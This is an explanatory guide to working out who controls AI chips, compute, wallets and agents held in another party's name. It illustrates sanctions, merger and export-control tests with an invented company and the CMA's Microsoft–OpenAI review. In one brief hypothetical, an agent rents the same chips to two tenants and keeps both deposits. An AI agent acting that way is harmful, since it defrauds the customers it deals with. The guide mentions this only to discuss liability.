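# How to identify who controls AI compute, funds or agents held in another party's name

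## What it means to control something another party owns

Control of an asset is the power to decide what happens to it. The owner usually has that power, but sometimes another party does. For example, a guardian may run a child's business, or someone who appears in no register may tell a company's only director what to sign. AI has added to the kinds of asset that one party owns and another controls, including the specialised chips on which AI models train and run, the computing capacity those chips supply ("compute"), and AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks such as trading or writing code with little supervision. The money that agents earn and spend can also be held in another party's name. Attribution means showing, with reasons, which party controls such an asset or is responsible for an agent's action.

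Larkfield Ltd is an invented company that owns 400 AI chips, housed in a data centre run by another company. It also owns a cryptocurrency wallet and has an account with an AI developer, through which it runs five agents that find customers to rent the chips and negotiate the price. Its only director and only shareholder is Nora Pell, who works for a firm that supplies directors to many companies. Owen Marsh is not named in any public document, but Pell signs whatever he sends her, and he writes the agents' standing instructions. He also keeps in his desk her resignation and a transfer of her shares, both signed by her but undated.

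A few others also have some control over these assets or benefit from them. A bank lent the money for the chips, and Larkfield may not sell them without the bank's consent. A laboratory abroad rents nine-tenths of the capacity and decides what to run on it. Each payment from the wallet needs two digital keys, Pell's and Marsh's, and most of the money goes to a trust for Marsh's daughter. The freelance engineer who set up the agents still has the administrator password.

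### Title, beneficial ownership and effective control

Legal title is ownership that a court or a register would recognise. Larkfield has title to the chips, and Pell has title to Larkfield's shares. An asset's nominal owner is the party in whose name it is held. A nominal owner who acts on someone else's instructions is a nominee, as Pell is for Marsh. Legal title can differ from what people call ownership in everyday speech. The economist Gardiner Means pointed out in *The Separation of Ownership and Control in American Industry* (1931) that Henry Ford, strictly speaking, owned no factories, because they all belonged to a corporation whose shares he and his family owned.

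Beneficial ownership, as used here, is a term from anti-money-laundering law. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, defines the beneficial owner as the natural person who ultimately owns or controls a company or other arrangement. FATF's Caribbean counterpart, CFATF (2021), presents the definition as also covering the person on whose behalf someone conducts a transaction. A company can never be a beneficial owner, so the search has to continue until it reaches a human being, who in Larkfield's case is Marsh.

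A person can be a beneficial owner without receiving any benefit, because control is enough. The Tax Justice Network, a campaign group, has long wanted to add benefit as a separate ground, and it cites Colombia, where the right to receive dividends already counts. Under that approach, Marsh's daughter might be listed as a beneficial owner alongside her father. This would help an investigator who has traced the money but not yet identified who is in control, though it would also list a girl who may never have heard of Larkfield.

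Effective control is the practical power to decide how an asset or agent is used, whoever legally owns it. A person, company or government can have this power. FATF uses the similar phrase "ultimate effective control" more narrowly, to mean control exercised through a chain of ownership or other indirect means.

### Five powers

"Control" is too coarse a word for Larkfield. It helps to break it into five powers and ask about each of them separately.

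The power to direct use is the power to choose what the chips compute, whom the wallet pays or what an agent sets out to do. Different parties can hold this power at different levels. Marsh picks the tenants, and the laboratory picks the jobs once it has its lease.

The power to exclude, or to keep everyone else out, works much better on some assets than on others. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) observe in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that chips are physical, so somebody can lock users out of them, whereas restricting access to data, algorithms or trained models is much harder. An agent is closer to the second group. If the engineer copied Marsh's instructions last year, he can run a copy of the agent elsewhere, and closing Larkfield's account will not stop it.

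The power to take the benefit covers both income and the results of a computation, which may be worth far more than the rent. Means would have objected to including this power on the list, because he defined ownership as having interests in an enterprise and control as having powers over it. When a child inherits a business, the child has the interests and the guardian has the powers. His objection is fair, and it can be met by counting only the power to decide where the benefit goes. Marsh, who decides that the daughter receives money, has this power, and she does not.

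The power to transfer is the power to sell the asset or hand it over, and it is part of how commercial law defines control of digital assets. Two parties often share this power, with one able to start a sale and the other able to stop it.

The fifth power is the power to replace whoever exercises the other four. Means identified corporate control with this power, writing that "the control" lies with whoever has the actual power to select the board of directors, or most of it, by votes or by pressure.

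| Power | Chips | Wallet | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct use | Marsh picks tenants; the laboratory picks jobs | Marsh names the payee | Marsh, through the standing instructions |
| Exclude others | The data-centre company, which runs the doors and logins | Pell or Marsh, by withholding a key | The engineer, with the password; the AI developer, which can close the account |
| Take the benefit | The laboratory takes the results; the rent goes to the wallet | Marsh, who sends it to the trust | Larkfield, through the rents the agents bring in |
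| Transfer | Pell signs on Marsh's word; the bank can refuse | Pell and Marsh together | The engineer, by handing over the password |
| Replace the others | Marsh, by removing Pell; the bank, after a default | Nobody, without both keys | Pell as account holder, on Marsh's word |

Marsh appears more often than anyone else, but not everywhere. He can take over the company by dating the two papers in his desk, but he would still lack Pell's key, so a dispute between them would freeze the money. The engineer could take the agents tonight, although nobody would say he is in charge.

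So "who controls it?" has several true answers. An official who wants to know which foreign organisation is getting the computing power needs the laboratory's name. A bank's anti-money-laundering officer needs Marsh's name. Someone who has to get the chips switched off within the hour needs to call the data-centre company.

### Influence, dependence and responsibility

Means acknowledged that each worker in a company, "from president to office boy", has a degree of control over it, as do customers, suppliers, bankers and the government. He therefore reserved the word "control" for the major powers, and admitted that the line is never sharp unless someone defines it for a particular purpose. Official language can be looser still. The Council of Europe's *Transparency and beneficial ownership* describes the aim as finding the ultimate natural person "exercising influence" over an entity, which,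 read literally, could include a friend whose advice sways the people running it.

One workable way to separate influence from control is to ask what happens after a refusal. The laboratory has influence over Marsh because it can press for a lower rent, but if Marsh refuses, the rent does not change. Marsh controls Pell, who is removed by the evening if she refuses Marsh.

Dependence is also different from control. Larkfield cannot run without electricity, but the power company decides nothing about the chips. A supplier or lender gains control when it uses the threat of withdrawal to dictate choices. Means gave the standard example of a bank that determines the policy of a corporation deeply in its debt. Larkfield's bank has a veto over one kind of decision. If Larkfield missed its payments and the bank began to choose the tenants, the bank would take over the power to direct use without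 any register changing.

Someone who controls very little can still be legally responsible. Pell is a director and has a director's duties, regardless of what she read before signing. The Tax Justice Network imagines a founder with no technical background who pays for an AI system to run a company. The founder has no real say in the company's decisions, but the law might still treat the founder as its beneficial owner and impose liability.

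Paperwork can also omit the person who has control. In a voting trust, named trustees vote the shareholders' stock and openly accept the duties that go with it. Means contrasted this with most other forms of control, which change hands privately, often without the public knowing who holds them. He suspected that large companies made little use of voting trusts because the people who wanted control did not want the liabilities. Marsh may be absent from the paperwork for the same reason, although that is only a suspicion.

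### Ownership without control in economic theory

Means's article grew out of the research for *The Modern Corporation and Private Property*, the book he wrote with the lawyer Adolf Berle. Bratton (2020), in *The Modern Corporation and Private Property Revisited*, credits Means with the original book's statistics on the separation of ownership and control. In one of the cases, the Van Sweringen brothers stacked holding companies to control eight major railroads, with assets of over $2 billion, on an investment of less than $20 million. Their money made up a quarter of one per cent of the capital in one railway at the bottom of the stack.

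A congressional committee looked behind the names of brokers and nominees to find the real holders of Pennsylvania Railroad stock. Tracing them lowered the measured combined holding of the twenty largest holders from 3.6 per cent to 2.7 per cent, and the largest had about a third of one per cent. Because ownership was so scattered, the existing managers chose the committee that collected the small shareholders' votes, and so in practice chose their own successors.

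The 1929 fight at Standard Oil of Indiana is probably the most useful of Means's examples for an investigator. John D. Rockefeller Jr. had dominated the company for years with 14.5 per cent of the voting stock. When he asked the chairman, Colonel Stewart, to resign, Stewart refused. Rockefeller had to canvass the shareholders at considerable expense, and won with 59 per cent of all the votes outstanding. Until the quarrel, nobody could have said for certain which of the two had control, because there is little evidence of control until a dispute shows who gives way.

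Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, virtually define ownership as the power to exercise control, whereas Means separates the two. They reason that no contract can cover everything. A contract can give away specific rights over an asset, but the owner keeps every right it leaves out, the residual right. In their example, a publisher pays a printer for a fixed number of copies, and then news arrives that makes a second print run profitable. The contract doesn't cover a second run, so the owner of the press can refuse to print it or hold out for a larger share of the profit. Because each side foresees that bargain, it invests more or less in the relationship at the start.

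Their definition fits Larkfield badly because it would put Pell's company in control, but their method is still useful. Suppose the laboratory's lease fixes the hours and the price but does not cover whether Larkfield may replace the chips halfway through. Whoever settled the last question the lease left open has the residual control in practice, and an investigator will learn more from emails about that decision than from the lease.

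The gap between the right to decide and the actual deciding is the subject of Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*. Formal authority is the right to decide. Real authority is effective control over decisions. In their model a superior and a subordinate each try to learn which of several projects is worth doing. The superior succeeds with probability *E* and then picks her own favourite. If she fails, and the subordinate has succeeded (probability *e*), she approves his proposal, because choosing blindly could be worse. Her expected payoff is

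$$u_P = E\,B + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B - g_P(E)$$

where *B* is the profit from her favourite project, α (above 0 and at most 1) measures how well his favourite serves her, and *g* is what it costs her to find things out. The subordinate has real authority with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. Put in 0.2 for *E* and 0.9 for *e*, and he in effect makes 72 per cent of the decisions, she makes 20 per cent, and in the remaining 8 per cent neither knows enough to act. Overload and urgency both push real authority downwards.

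Pell has approved everything put in front of her for two years. That record is consistent with her being a nominee, but an overworked superior who trusts a well-informed subordinate would leave the same one. The two cases differ in who holds the fifth power. A superior can dismiss the subordinate whose proposals she approves, but Pell cannot dismiss Marsh, and he can remove her.

Marsh may have the same problem one level down. He has formal authority over five agents that negotiate all day, faster than he can read. If he only glances at their deals, much of the real authority over who rents the chips has passed to them, and in an extreme case there may be no human controller.

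### Who asks, and in what order to work

Export-control officers have a new reason to ask who controls the companies that use a data centre. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required a licence for certain advanced chips when a party knows they are going to a data centre that supplies more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in, or with an ultimate parent in, China and certain other places. The ultimate parent is the company at the top of the chain of ownership or control. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) explains that the rule can apply to a chip that never moves, if a customer in a restricted country rents it remotely. Data centres and cloud providers therefore also have reason to ask who controls their customers. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced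 Computing* (2026), the US authorities expect exporters to keep records of a data centre's checks on its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns or controls them.

Other parties have different reasons to ask who controls Larkfield. A sanctions officer wants to know whether a blacklisted person does. An auditor must decide whether Larkfield belongs in a larger group's accounts, and a competition authority may suspect that Marsh controls two rival bidders for compute. People harmed by an agent need someone to sue who can pay. If one of the five agents rents the same chips to two tenants and takes both deposits, the tenant left without chips may need to look beyond Larkfield, because its wallet may be empty.

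An investigator first chooses the test for control, because the applicable law determines which power matters and whether the search may stop at a human being, an ultimate parent or a certain percentage of the shares. The next step is to trace the owners through documents, which are easy to collect and supply names to look for later, but are seldom all in one place. FATF warns in its *Guidance on Beneficial Ownership for Legal Persons* that criminal networks commonly put the company, the assets, the advisers and the bank accounts in different countries, so that no single authority sees the whole arrangement.

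The investigator then examines the asset or agent's own login records, keys and instructions, and checks who last changed them. Marsh's name would probably first appear at this stage, and the investigator would go back to the registers to look for it. The last step is to weigh the evidence. The investigator would give considerable weight to the undated papers in the desk and less to Pell's two years of signatures.

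## Choosing the test of control

The choice of test can determine who is found to control an asset. Suppose two investors each put up 49 per cent of the money for a fund that buys AI chips but have no say in how it runs, while a third puts up 2 per cent and takes every decision. If the third investor is on a US sanctions list, the fund itself will normally not be frozen, because sanctioned people own less than half of it. But officials who review foreign investment in the United States would conclude that this investor alone controls the fund. Both answers are correct, because the tests serve different purposes. A bank that screens thousands of payments for sanctioned owners needs a rule that a clerk can apply, whereas someone reviewing a single investment has time to read the contracts and is concerned about what the investor might do later.

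A cloud provider that writes its own customer rules has more freedom to choose a test of control than an official whose test is fixed by law. It should decide which risks it wants to guard against before it decides what to ask customers for.

### A fixed share of ownership

In the simplest test, the investigator adds up the shares that certain people hold and checks whether the total reaches a set threshold. US sanctions on Venezuela, for example, freeze a company's property if sanctioned people together own 50 per cent or more of the company, directly or indirectly, even if the company itself is not on a sanctions list. The rule is in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of its regulations.

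Two people who apply such a rule to the same register should get the same answer. The rule is easy to apply, and companies can work out in advance where they stand, but evaders can do the same and stop at 49 per cent. Its typical error is to miss someone who controls a company through a contract, a board seat or a compliant director, and US sanctions officials have knowingly accepted that error. *31 CFR 546.412*, a rule from OFAC, the Treasury office that runs US sanctions, does not freeze a company's property solely because a sanctioned person leads it or "otherwise exercises control". If Marsh were sanctioned, he could dictate every payment Larkfield makes, and the company would still escape such a rule unless someone proved that Pell holds her shares for him.

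Lawmakers can address the gap by adding other tests alongside the ownership threshold. Under one of the Iran rules in the *Code of Federal Regulations*, control also includes holding a majority of the board seats or controlling the entity's actions, policies or personnel decisions by any other means. That wording would cover Marsh, but a clerk could no longer apply the rule using only a share register.

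### The power to decide, used or not

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases of US businesses, uses a much wider definition. eCFR's *§ 800.208 Control* defines control as the power, "direct or indirect, whether or not exercised", to determine, direct or decide important matters affecting a company. That power can come from a majority or dominant minority of the votes, board seats, a special share, a contract, an informal arrangement to act together, or "other means".

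The important matters include selling the main assets, merging or dissolving the company, closing or moving its research facilities, major spending, new lines of business, significant contracts, and hiring and firing senior managers. They also include handling confidential technical information and appointing or dismissing employees with access to sensitive technology, both of which are particularly relevant to AI companies.

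The regulation comes with worked examples, and in these five the small stakes bring control while the larger ones do not.

| Investor's stake | Other rights | Control? |
|---|---|---|
| 2%, as general partner | Sole authority over all important matters | Yes |
| 7% | May terminate the company's significant contracts | Yes |
| 9% | Vetoes over important matters, including the dismissal of senior executives | Yes |
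| 13% | One of seven board seats and standard minority protections | No |
| 20% | A binding promise to stay passive, plus two standard protections | No |

The standard minority protections are vetoes that stop a majority from depriving a small investor of its money. For instance, a minority shareholder may block the sale of substantially all the company's assets, or block contracts between the company and its majority investors. These vetoes do not by themselves amount to control, but any other veto needs closer examination.

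This test suits a decision that officials must take before anything has gone wrong, since they can find the power in documents without waiting for someone to use it. Marsh would have control from the day Pell signed the undated papers. The test's typical error is to find too many controllers. In a variant of the partnership example, the two 49 per cent partners can veto major investments and choose the fund's representatives on other companies' boards, so all three partners have control. That result is sensible for a security reviewer, who wants to know about everyone with power over the company, but much less useful to a court trying to establish whose decision caused a particular loss.

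### Control in fact and material influence

UK merger law has three levels of control, which the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) explains in its guidance. A controlling interest generally means more than half of the votes. Control in fact (*de facto* control) is the ability to determine a company's policy with fewer votes. Material influence is the ability to affect policy without being able to determine it. "Policy" here means commercial strategy, including budgets, business plans and senior appointments.

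To prove control in fact, an investigator has to show that one party can get its way. Attendance at meetings matters a good deal, because if the holders of only 60 per cent of the votes turn up, anyone with more than 30 per cent wins every ordinary vote. The CMA also recognises that an investor's industry expertise can lead a company to give the investor's advice more weight than its shareholding would warrant. This test can reach someone with no title, which makes it the closest of the five to effective control. But control in fact is hard to prove, because agreement and obedience can leave the same record, as with Pell's signatures. An investigator may therefore mistake agreement between two people for control, or miss a controller who has never needed to insist.

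Material influence has a lower threshold, and it too requires only the ability, even if nobody has used it. A holder of more than 25 per cent of the votes in a UK company can generally block a special resolution, which companies often need for commercially significant decisions, and the CMA considers such a holding likely to confer material influence. At the same 60 per cent attendance, just over 15 per cent could block one. The CMA has rarely found material influence below 15 per cent, so Rockefeller's stake in Standard Oil of Indiana would have been borderline.

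Contracts can also create material influence. For the CMA, it can be enough that a lender could threaten to withdraw its loans, or that a supplier could threaten to withdraw an important input that the company can't readily buy elsewhere. Compute can be such an input.

Such an open test covers much more than a numerical threshold does, but companies find it hard to predict. Clifford Chance, a law firm, complained that the draft of this guidance did not specify when a stake below 15 per cent would count. In January 2026 the UK government proposed a closed list of factors. According to Paul Hastings' *UK government launches consultation to refine competition regime*, it would cover shareholdings, votes, board seats, vetoes, access to confidential strategy, and commercial, financial or consultancy arrangements. That leaves out very little, and Davis Polk's *Major changes to UK merger control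 proposed* predicts that the authority would still have wide discretion to capture most deals.

### The headquarters of the ultimate parent

Under the US remote-access rule for chips, an investigator must establish where a data centre's customer and its ultimate parent are headquartered. The investigator does not need to prove that the parent ever gave an order, and a company cannot avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in a country the rule does not restrict.

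This test can identify the wrong party. Larkfield has no corporate parent because its only shareholder is a person, so someone who stops at the top company will record Larkfield's own address and miss Marsh. A laboratory based in a permitted country might also run every job for a client in a restricted one, and the test would then identify the headquarters correctly but miss the client. The test can also err in the opposite direction, by pointing to a foreign parent that has left its subsidiary alone for years and doesn't know what it computes.

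### The CMA's decision on Microsoft and OpenAI

On 17 November 2023, the board of the non-profit that ran OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Two days later Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and exclusive supplier of compute, announced that it had hired him, and then offered a job to any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow. By the evening of 21 November, Altman was set to return to OpenAI with a largely new board. The CMA opened an investigation that December, which led to its *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025).

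Microsoft acknowledged that it had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019. The admission probably did it little harm, because it was too late for the CMA to review the 2019 change. The CMA would have had a case only if Microsoft had moved from material influence to control in fact. OpenAI at first denied that Microsoft had either material influence or control. In September 2024 it gave a different account and described Microsoft's hold over five critical inputs. That autumn it also complained that Microsoft had an incentive to use OpenAI's planned restructuring to gain more influence. Each company had a stake in the answer, so the investigators were right to spend their time on internal documents from both.

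The CMA looked first at money and governance. Microsoft had invested over $13 billion in OpenAI but had few formal powers. It could not appoint a director, and its vetoes were mostly the ordinary protections of a financial investor. It had never used an earlier right to appoint someone to the non-profit's board, which had since lapsed. The CMA learned more from internal documents than from the contracts. The documents contained evidence of regular contact between Microsoft and OpenAI's senior managers, and instances in which Microsoft had used its position as the largest funder to exert considerable influence.

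The authority decided that Microsoft had been "an influential actor, rather than a driver" in the Altman affair. The board had not consulted Microsoft about the dismissal and gave it less than an hour's notice. Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but a large majority of OpenAI's staff had also threatened to resign. Microsoft gave its views on the new board through Altman, and they were not decisive. Control had been easier to identify at Standard Oil of Indiana, where Rockefeller could ask the shareholders to vote the chairman out. Microsoft had no such vote, so it supported people who were already pushing for the outcome it wanted.

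The CMA considered whether Microsoft could use OpenAI's dependence on its compute to determine OpenAI's commercial policy. Documents from both companies suggested that Microsoft could at least apply significant pressure. Its position had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies that used rival clouds. In January 2025, the two companies changed the terms. Microsoft kept only a right of first refusal over new capacity, so OpenAI could buy elsewhere whatever Microsoft did not supply. OpenAI could also build extra capacity, mainly for research and training, which allowed it to pursue Stargate, a venture with a proposed initial investment of $100 billion. Microsoft remained the exclusive supplier for OpenAI's API, the service through which other companies build on its models. Even after these changes, the CMA thought that compute gave Microsoft a high degree of influence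 over OpenAI.

The remaining source was intellectual property. Microsoft had an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's technology, and the contracts gave it some say over what OpenAI did commercially. In early 2023 OpenAI approached Microsoft about a collaboration with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product, and it did not go ahead. OpenAI also discussed a deal with Apple, and Microsoft seems to have had no objection. The published decision redacts most details of these episodes, so an outsider cannot tell how close the case was.

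The CMA concluded that Microsoft had a high level of material influence over OpenAI but did not determine its policy. OpenAI had acted against Microsoft's interests by finding other sources of compute, raising money from new investors and striking deals with third parties. Microsoft also cited ChatGPT Enterprise, which OpenAI had launched for Microsoft's own business customers. If the test of control is what happens after a refusal, this evidence suggests that Microsoft lacked control, because OpenAI had refused several times and survived.

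The finding applies to March 2025. The authority wrote that Microsoft did not "currently" have control, and relied particularly on changes the companies had announced six weeks earlier. It is much less clear whether the authority would have reached the same view of the partnership in the summer of 2023, before the new investors and compute terms.

Macfarlanes' *Open and shut* puts the investigation at 15 months, spent mainly on whether the authority had jurisdiction. TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* reports that critics suspected government pressure for economic growth had shaped the result, and notes that the decision came one day after the formal inquiry began. That one-day gap is poor evidence of haste, because the substantive work had been under way since 2023, but that doesn't rule out government pressure.

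US foreign-investment reviewers might have reached a different conclusion on these facts if Microsoft were not American. Under the US definition, a foreign investor with a 7 per cent stake and a right to terminate significant contracts has control. If Microsoft's contractual rights let it stop OpenAI from making important deals, a reviewer could have found control without asking how often OpenAI had acted independently.

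### What the October 2025 restructuring changed

OpenAI reorganised its business in October 2025 as OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose). Microsoft held about 27 per cent after the reorganisation. PPC Land's *Microsoft and OpenAI restructure partnership with new governance framework* puts its holding before the latest funding rounds at 32.5 per cent. Microsoft also gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's compute, and OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business (Microsoft, 2025).

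Comparing Microsoft's 27 per cent with the UK's 25 per cent marker does not settle the question of control. The 27 per cent is a share of the equity, counted as if every convertible interest had already become shares, and Microsoft's share of the votes may differ. The 25 per cent marker also depends on the right to block special resolutions in a UK company. Crossing it would add nothing, because Microsoft already had material influence. A new claim that Microsoft has de facto control would need evidence about votes and board appointments, and the old evidence about compute is now weaker.

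It weakened again in April 2026, when Microsoft and OpenAI changed their agreement so that OpenAI could serve customers through any cloud provider. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive.

### Whether dependence amounts to control

Since late 2023, competition authorities in four jurisdictions have reviewed eight deals between AI laboratories and large technology companies, and have placed nearly all of them outside merger law. Vaithyanathan (2026), in *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure*, takes this as a sign that merger law applies the wrong test. A minority stake, an exclusive supply contract and informal access to the board can together give a company much of what it would get from a purchase, and companies can design each deal to fall outside merger law. She also objects that OpenAI's new suppliers, which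 most people would welcome as good for competition, became the evidence that kept Microsoft's deal outside merger law.

The objection about suppliers seems weak, since a company that can buy elsewhere is harder to control. Her point about accumulation is better, because an authority that examines one deal at a time can clear each one correctly and still end up with a market in which every leading laboratory relies on the same three or four companies.

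Contracts create only part of that reliance. BCLP's *Where dependence sits* (2026) compares OpenAI with its rival Anthropic, which has given its investor and supplier Amazon no comparable rights over its technology and uses chips from several companies. Anthropic still cannot move quickly, because once engineers have tuned a family of models to one kind of chip, shifting the work to another takes a lot of engineering and may reduce performance. Renegotiating a contract can remove an exclusivity clause but not this technical dependence.

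The legal reply is that dependence is not control. The CMA cites a tribunal judgment about Eurotunnel, under which economic dependence, exclusivity and close relations, alone or together, do not establish even material influence unless they enable one company to influence the other's strategic decisions. Dependence can also be mutual, and if it were enough for control, Microsoft and OpenAI would have controlled each other. Until April 2026, Microsoft risked losing access to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence, which their agreement defined as a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) quotes a person familiar with Microsoft's position as saying that the company had given up exclusivity "in return for certainty".

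The reply is right about what control means, but it does not show that the deals are harmless, and the CMA said expressly that its decision was not a finding that they were. Brazil used a discretionary power to order a review of one of the deals, Microsoft's with the AI company Inflection, because it resembled an ordinary acquisition in substance. Vaithyanathan would like merger law or advance regulation to cover accumulated dependence, but admits that a standard broad enough to do so would also cover ordinary investment.

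An investigator can avoid arguing over whether dependence counts as control by recording the two separately. The record of dependence would cover what the input is, who supplies it, how long it would take to replace, and whether the supplier has ever threatened to withhold it. A threat that changed a decision is evidence of control, or at least of material influence, while a long contract with no such threat is much weaker evidence.

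### Matching the test to the purpose

The last column assumes, where it matters, that Marsh is foreign or under sanctions.

| Purpose | Test | What to prove | Answer at Larkfield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze a sanctioned person's property | Fixed ownership share | Sanctioned people own half or more | Marsh, but only with proof that Pell's shares are his |
| Screen a foreign investor in an AI company | Power to decide, used or not | A right or other means to decide important matters | Marsh, through the papers in his desk |
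| Decide whether an influential investor has taken over | Control in fact | The investor can determine policy | Marsh, if Pell follows his instructions |
| Decide whether a minority stake or supply deal is open to merger review | Material influence | The investor or supplier can affect strategy | The bank, if it could use its loan to steer the choice of tenants |
| License chips for a data centre with foreign customers | Headquarters of the ultimate parent | Which company is at the top, and where it is based | The laboratory's parent, or the laboratory itself if it has none |

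## Tracing ownership through chains of companies

The shareholder listed in a company's register is often another company, so the person or parent company an investigator is looking for may be several levels up. The investigator collects the shareholdings and voting rights at each level, draws them as a diagram, calculates who has indirect control and then looks for control that does not come from shares. The first three steps are mostly clerical, and serious mistakes tend to happen when someone skips the fourth.

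### Collecting the holdings

For every company in the chain, the investigator records who holds its shares, what percentage of the capital and of the votes each holding carries, and the date of the document that proves it. Capital and votes need separate columns because the two percentages can differ widely. If a founder holds 10 of a company's 100 shares, and each of hers carries ten votes while the others carry one, she has 10 per cent of the capital but 53 per cent of the votes (100 out of 190).

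In the diagram, each person or company is a point, and each holding is an arrow from the holder to the company. The investigator works upwards from the company under examination until every chain ends at a person, a government, a widely held public company or a gap in the records. Working back down from any suspicious owner can also reveal a second stake, held through a company that the first search missed.

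The diagram should show where ownership is unknown. Suppose a blacklisted company owns 35 per cent of a chip buyer, people with no known link to it own 50 per cent, and a British Virgin Islands company with unknown owners holds the remaining 15 per cent. The blacklisted share is then between 35 and 50 per cent. If the legal threshold is 50 per cent, the seller cannot yet clear the buyer, and should spend its remaining effort finding out who owns the British Virgin Islands company.

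### Calculating indirect ownership

The two common ways to calculate an indirect stake can give opposite answers. One multiplies the percentages down the chain, which measures financial interest. Someone who owns half of a company that owns half of another would receive a quarter of the second company's profits if both paid out everything. The other method applies a threshold at each level, and if the stake meets it, everything the company owns is treated as the owner's.

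The US Treasury uses the second method for its 50 per cent sanctions rule. Under OFAC's *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons* (2014), a company at least 50 per cent owned by sanctioned ("blocked") persons is itself blocked, so its stakes in other companies count in full.

Suppose a sanctioned man holds 50 per cent of company A, which holds 50 per cent of company B. Multiplying the two stakes gives him 25 per cent of B. But the rule covers A, so A's whole 50 per cent of B counts, and the rule covers B too. If the chain continued in the same way, his financial interest in the fifth company would be about 3 per cent, and the rule would still cover it.

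Now suppose he owns 60 per cent of A and 60 per cent of another company, C. A owns 26 per cent of D, and C owns 25 per cent of it. Neither has anything close to half of D, but the rule covers both of them, and together they hold 51 per cent, so it covers D. Multiplication gives a much smaller figure:

$$0.6 \times 0.26 + 0.6 \times 0.25 = 0.306$$

The Treasury's method can also exclude a company that multiplication would include. If the same man owns 10 per cent of D directly and 49 per cent of A, which owns the other 90 per cent of D, his financial interest in D is 54.1 per cent. But the Treasury's method doesn't count any of A's stake towards his total, because he owns less than 50 per cent of A, so D is not covered.

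A similar rule works for votes. X controls Y if X and the companies that X controls together hold more than half of Y's votes. The definition is recursive, which means that it uses the word it is defining, but a computer or a patient clerk can apply it:

1. Start with a group that contains only X.
2. For every other company, add up the votes that the group holds.
3. Add to the group each company in which that total is more than half.
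4. Repeat the second and third steps until no new company joins.

Applying the sanctions rule instead means starting with all the sanctioned people at once, counting ownership rather than votes, and changing "more than half" to "half or more". The last change determines the result in the first example. A man with exactly half of A's votes can block a decision but cannot pass one alone, so under the voting rule he controls neither A nor B.

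Companies sometimes own shares in each other, and then multiplication never reaches the end of the chain. A matrix solves the problem. If *W* is the table of direct stakes, with one row for each holder and one column for each company, and *I* is the identity matrix, the sum over routes of every length is

$$W + W^2 + W^3 + \dots = W(I-W)^{-1}$$

For example, E owns 60 per cent of F, F owns 60 per cent of E, and an outside investor owns the other 40 per cent of E. Each trip around the loop multiplies her stake by 0.36, so her total financial interest in E is 0.4 / (1 − 0.36), or 62.5 per cent. Yet F can always outvote her in E. Under the voting rule, no outsider controls either company, and the directors who cast the two companies' votes make the decisions. Some countries forbid a subsidiary to vote shares in its parent, which here would bar each company from voting its shares in the other.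 The investor would then control E, because she would have its only usable votes, but whoever held most of F's other 40 per cent would control F.

### When nobody has a majority

Under the voting rule, a company also has no controller when its three shareholders have 49, 49 and 2 per cent of the votes. The Banzhaf index measures each shareholder's voting power by counting the winning combinations in which their votes are necessary. With a simple majority, any two of the three can win together, but nobody can win alone. Each shareholder is necessary in two winning pairs, and nobody is necessary when all three vote together. All three therefore have equal voting power, including the one with 2 per cent.

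If the company needs 75 per cent for a major decision, the two large holders share all the power and the small one has none. The small holder also has none if the other two are sisters who always vote together, but the index does not reflect this because it treats every combination as equally likely. The index can help an investigator decide whom to interview, but it is poor evidence of who has control. In the AI-chip fund described earlier, which had the same 49–49–2 split, a contract put the 2 per cent investor in charge, which no calculation from the votes would have shown.

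### The 25 per cent threshold

Anti-money-laundering law uses a lower threshold because it is meant to identify the people behind a company, including those who could not control it alone. FATF lets each country set the threshold for a controlling ownership interest, up to 25 per cent. EU Regulation 2024/1624, which applies from July 2027, sets it at 25 per cent or more. For indirect stakes, the regulation generally requires multiplying the shareholdings along each chain and adding the results.

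| Structure | Multiplied share | EU ownership threshold (25% or more) | US sanctions rule | Majority of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of A, which holds 50% of B | 25% of B | Met exactly | Covers B | No control |
| 60% of A and of C, which hold 26% and 25% of D | 30.6% of D | Met | Covers D | Control |
| 10% of D directly, and 49% of A, which holds 90% of D | 54.1% of D | Met | Does not cover D | No control |

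Both systems also cover control by means other than shares, but they differ on when a bank looks for it. Under FATF's standard, the bank looks for it when it doubts that the shareholders are the real owners, or when nobody has control through shares. The EU regulation requires the bank to look for it in parallel, whatever the shares show. The regulation's examples include the power to appoint or remove most of the board, vetoes, informal agreements, family relationships and nominees. At Larkfield, a bank that followed FATF's sequence might find that Pell holds 100 per cent of the shares, see no cause for doubt and stop. Under the EU rule it would have to keep looking, and would have a better chance of finding Marsh.

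If the search finds nobody, FATF's fallback is to record a senior manager. Anyone who finds a manager's name in a bank's ownership file should therefore check whether the manager owns anything or was recorded only because the bank found nobody else.

### The Affiliates Rule

The US Commerce Department adopted the Treasury's method for exports but has since suspended it. Its Bureau of Industry and Security keeps the Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence to receive certain goods under US export controls. The list traditionally covered a named company and its branches but not legally separate subsidiaries, so a company could set up a new subsidiary abroad and keep buying. The Bureau's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), usually called the Affiliates Rule, extends the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50 per cent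 owned by listed parties. It also covers foreign companies owned to the same extent by parties on a list of military end users or by people under certain Treasury sanctions.

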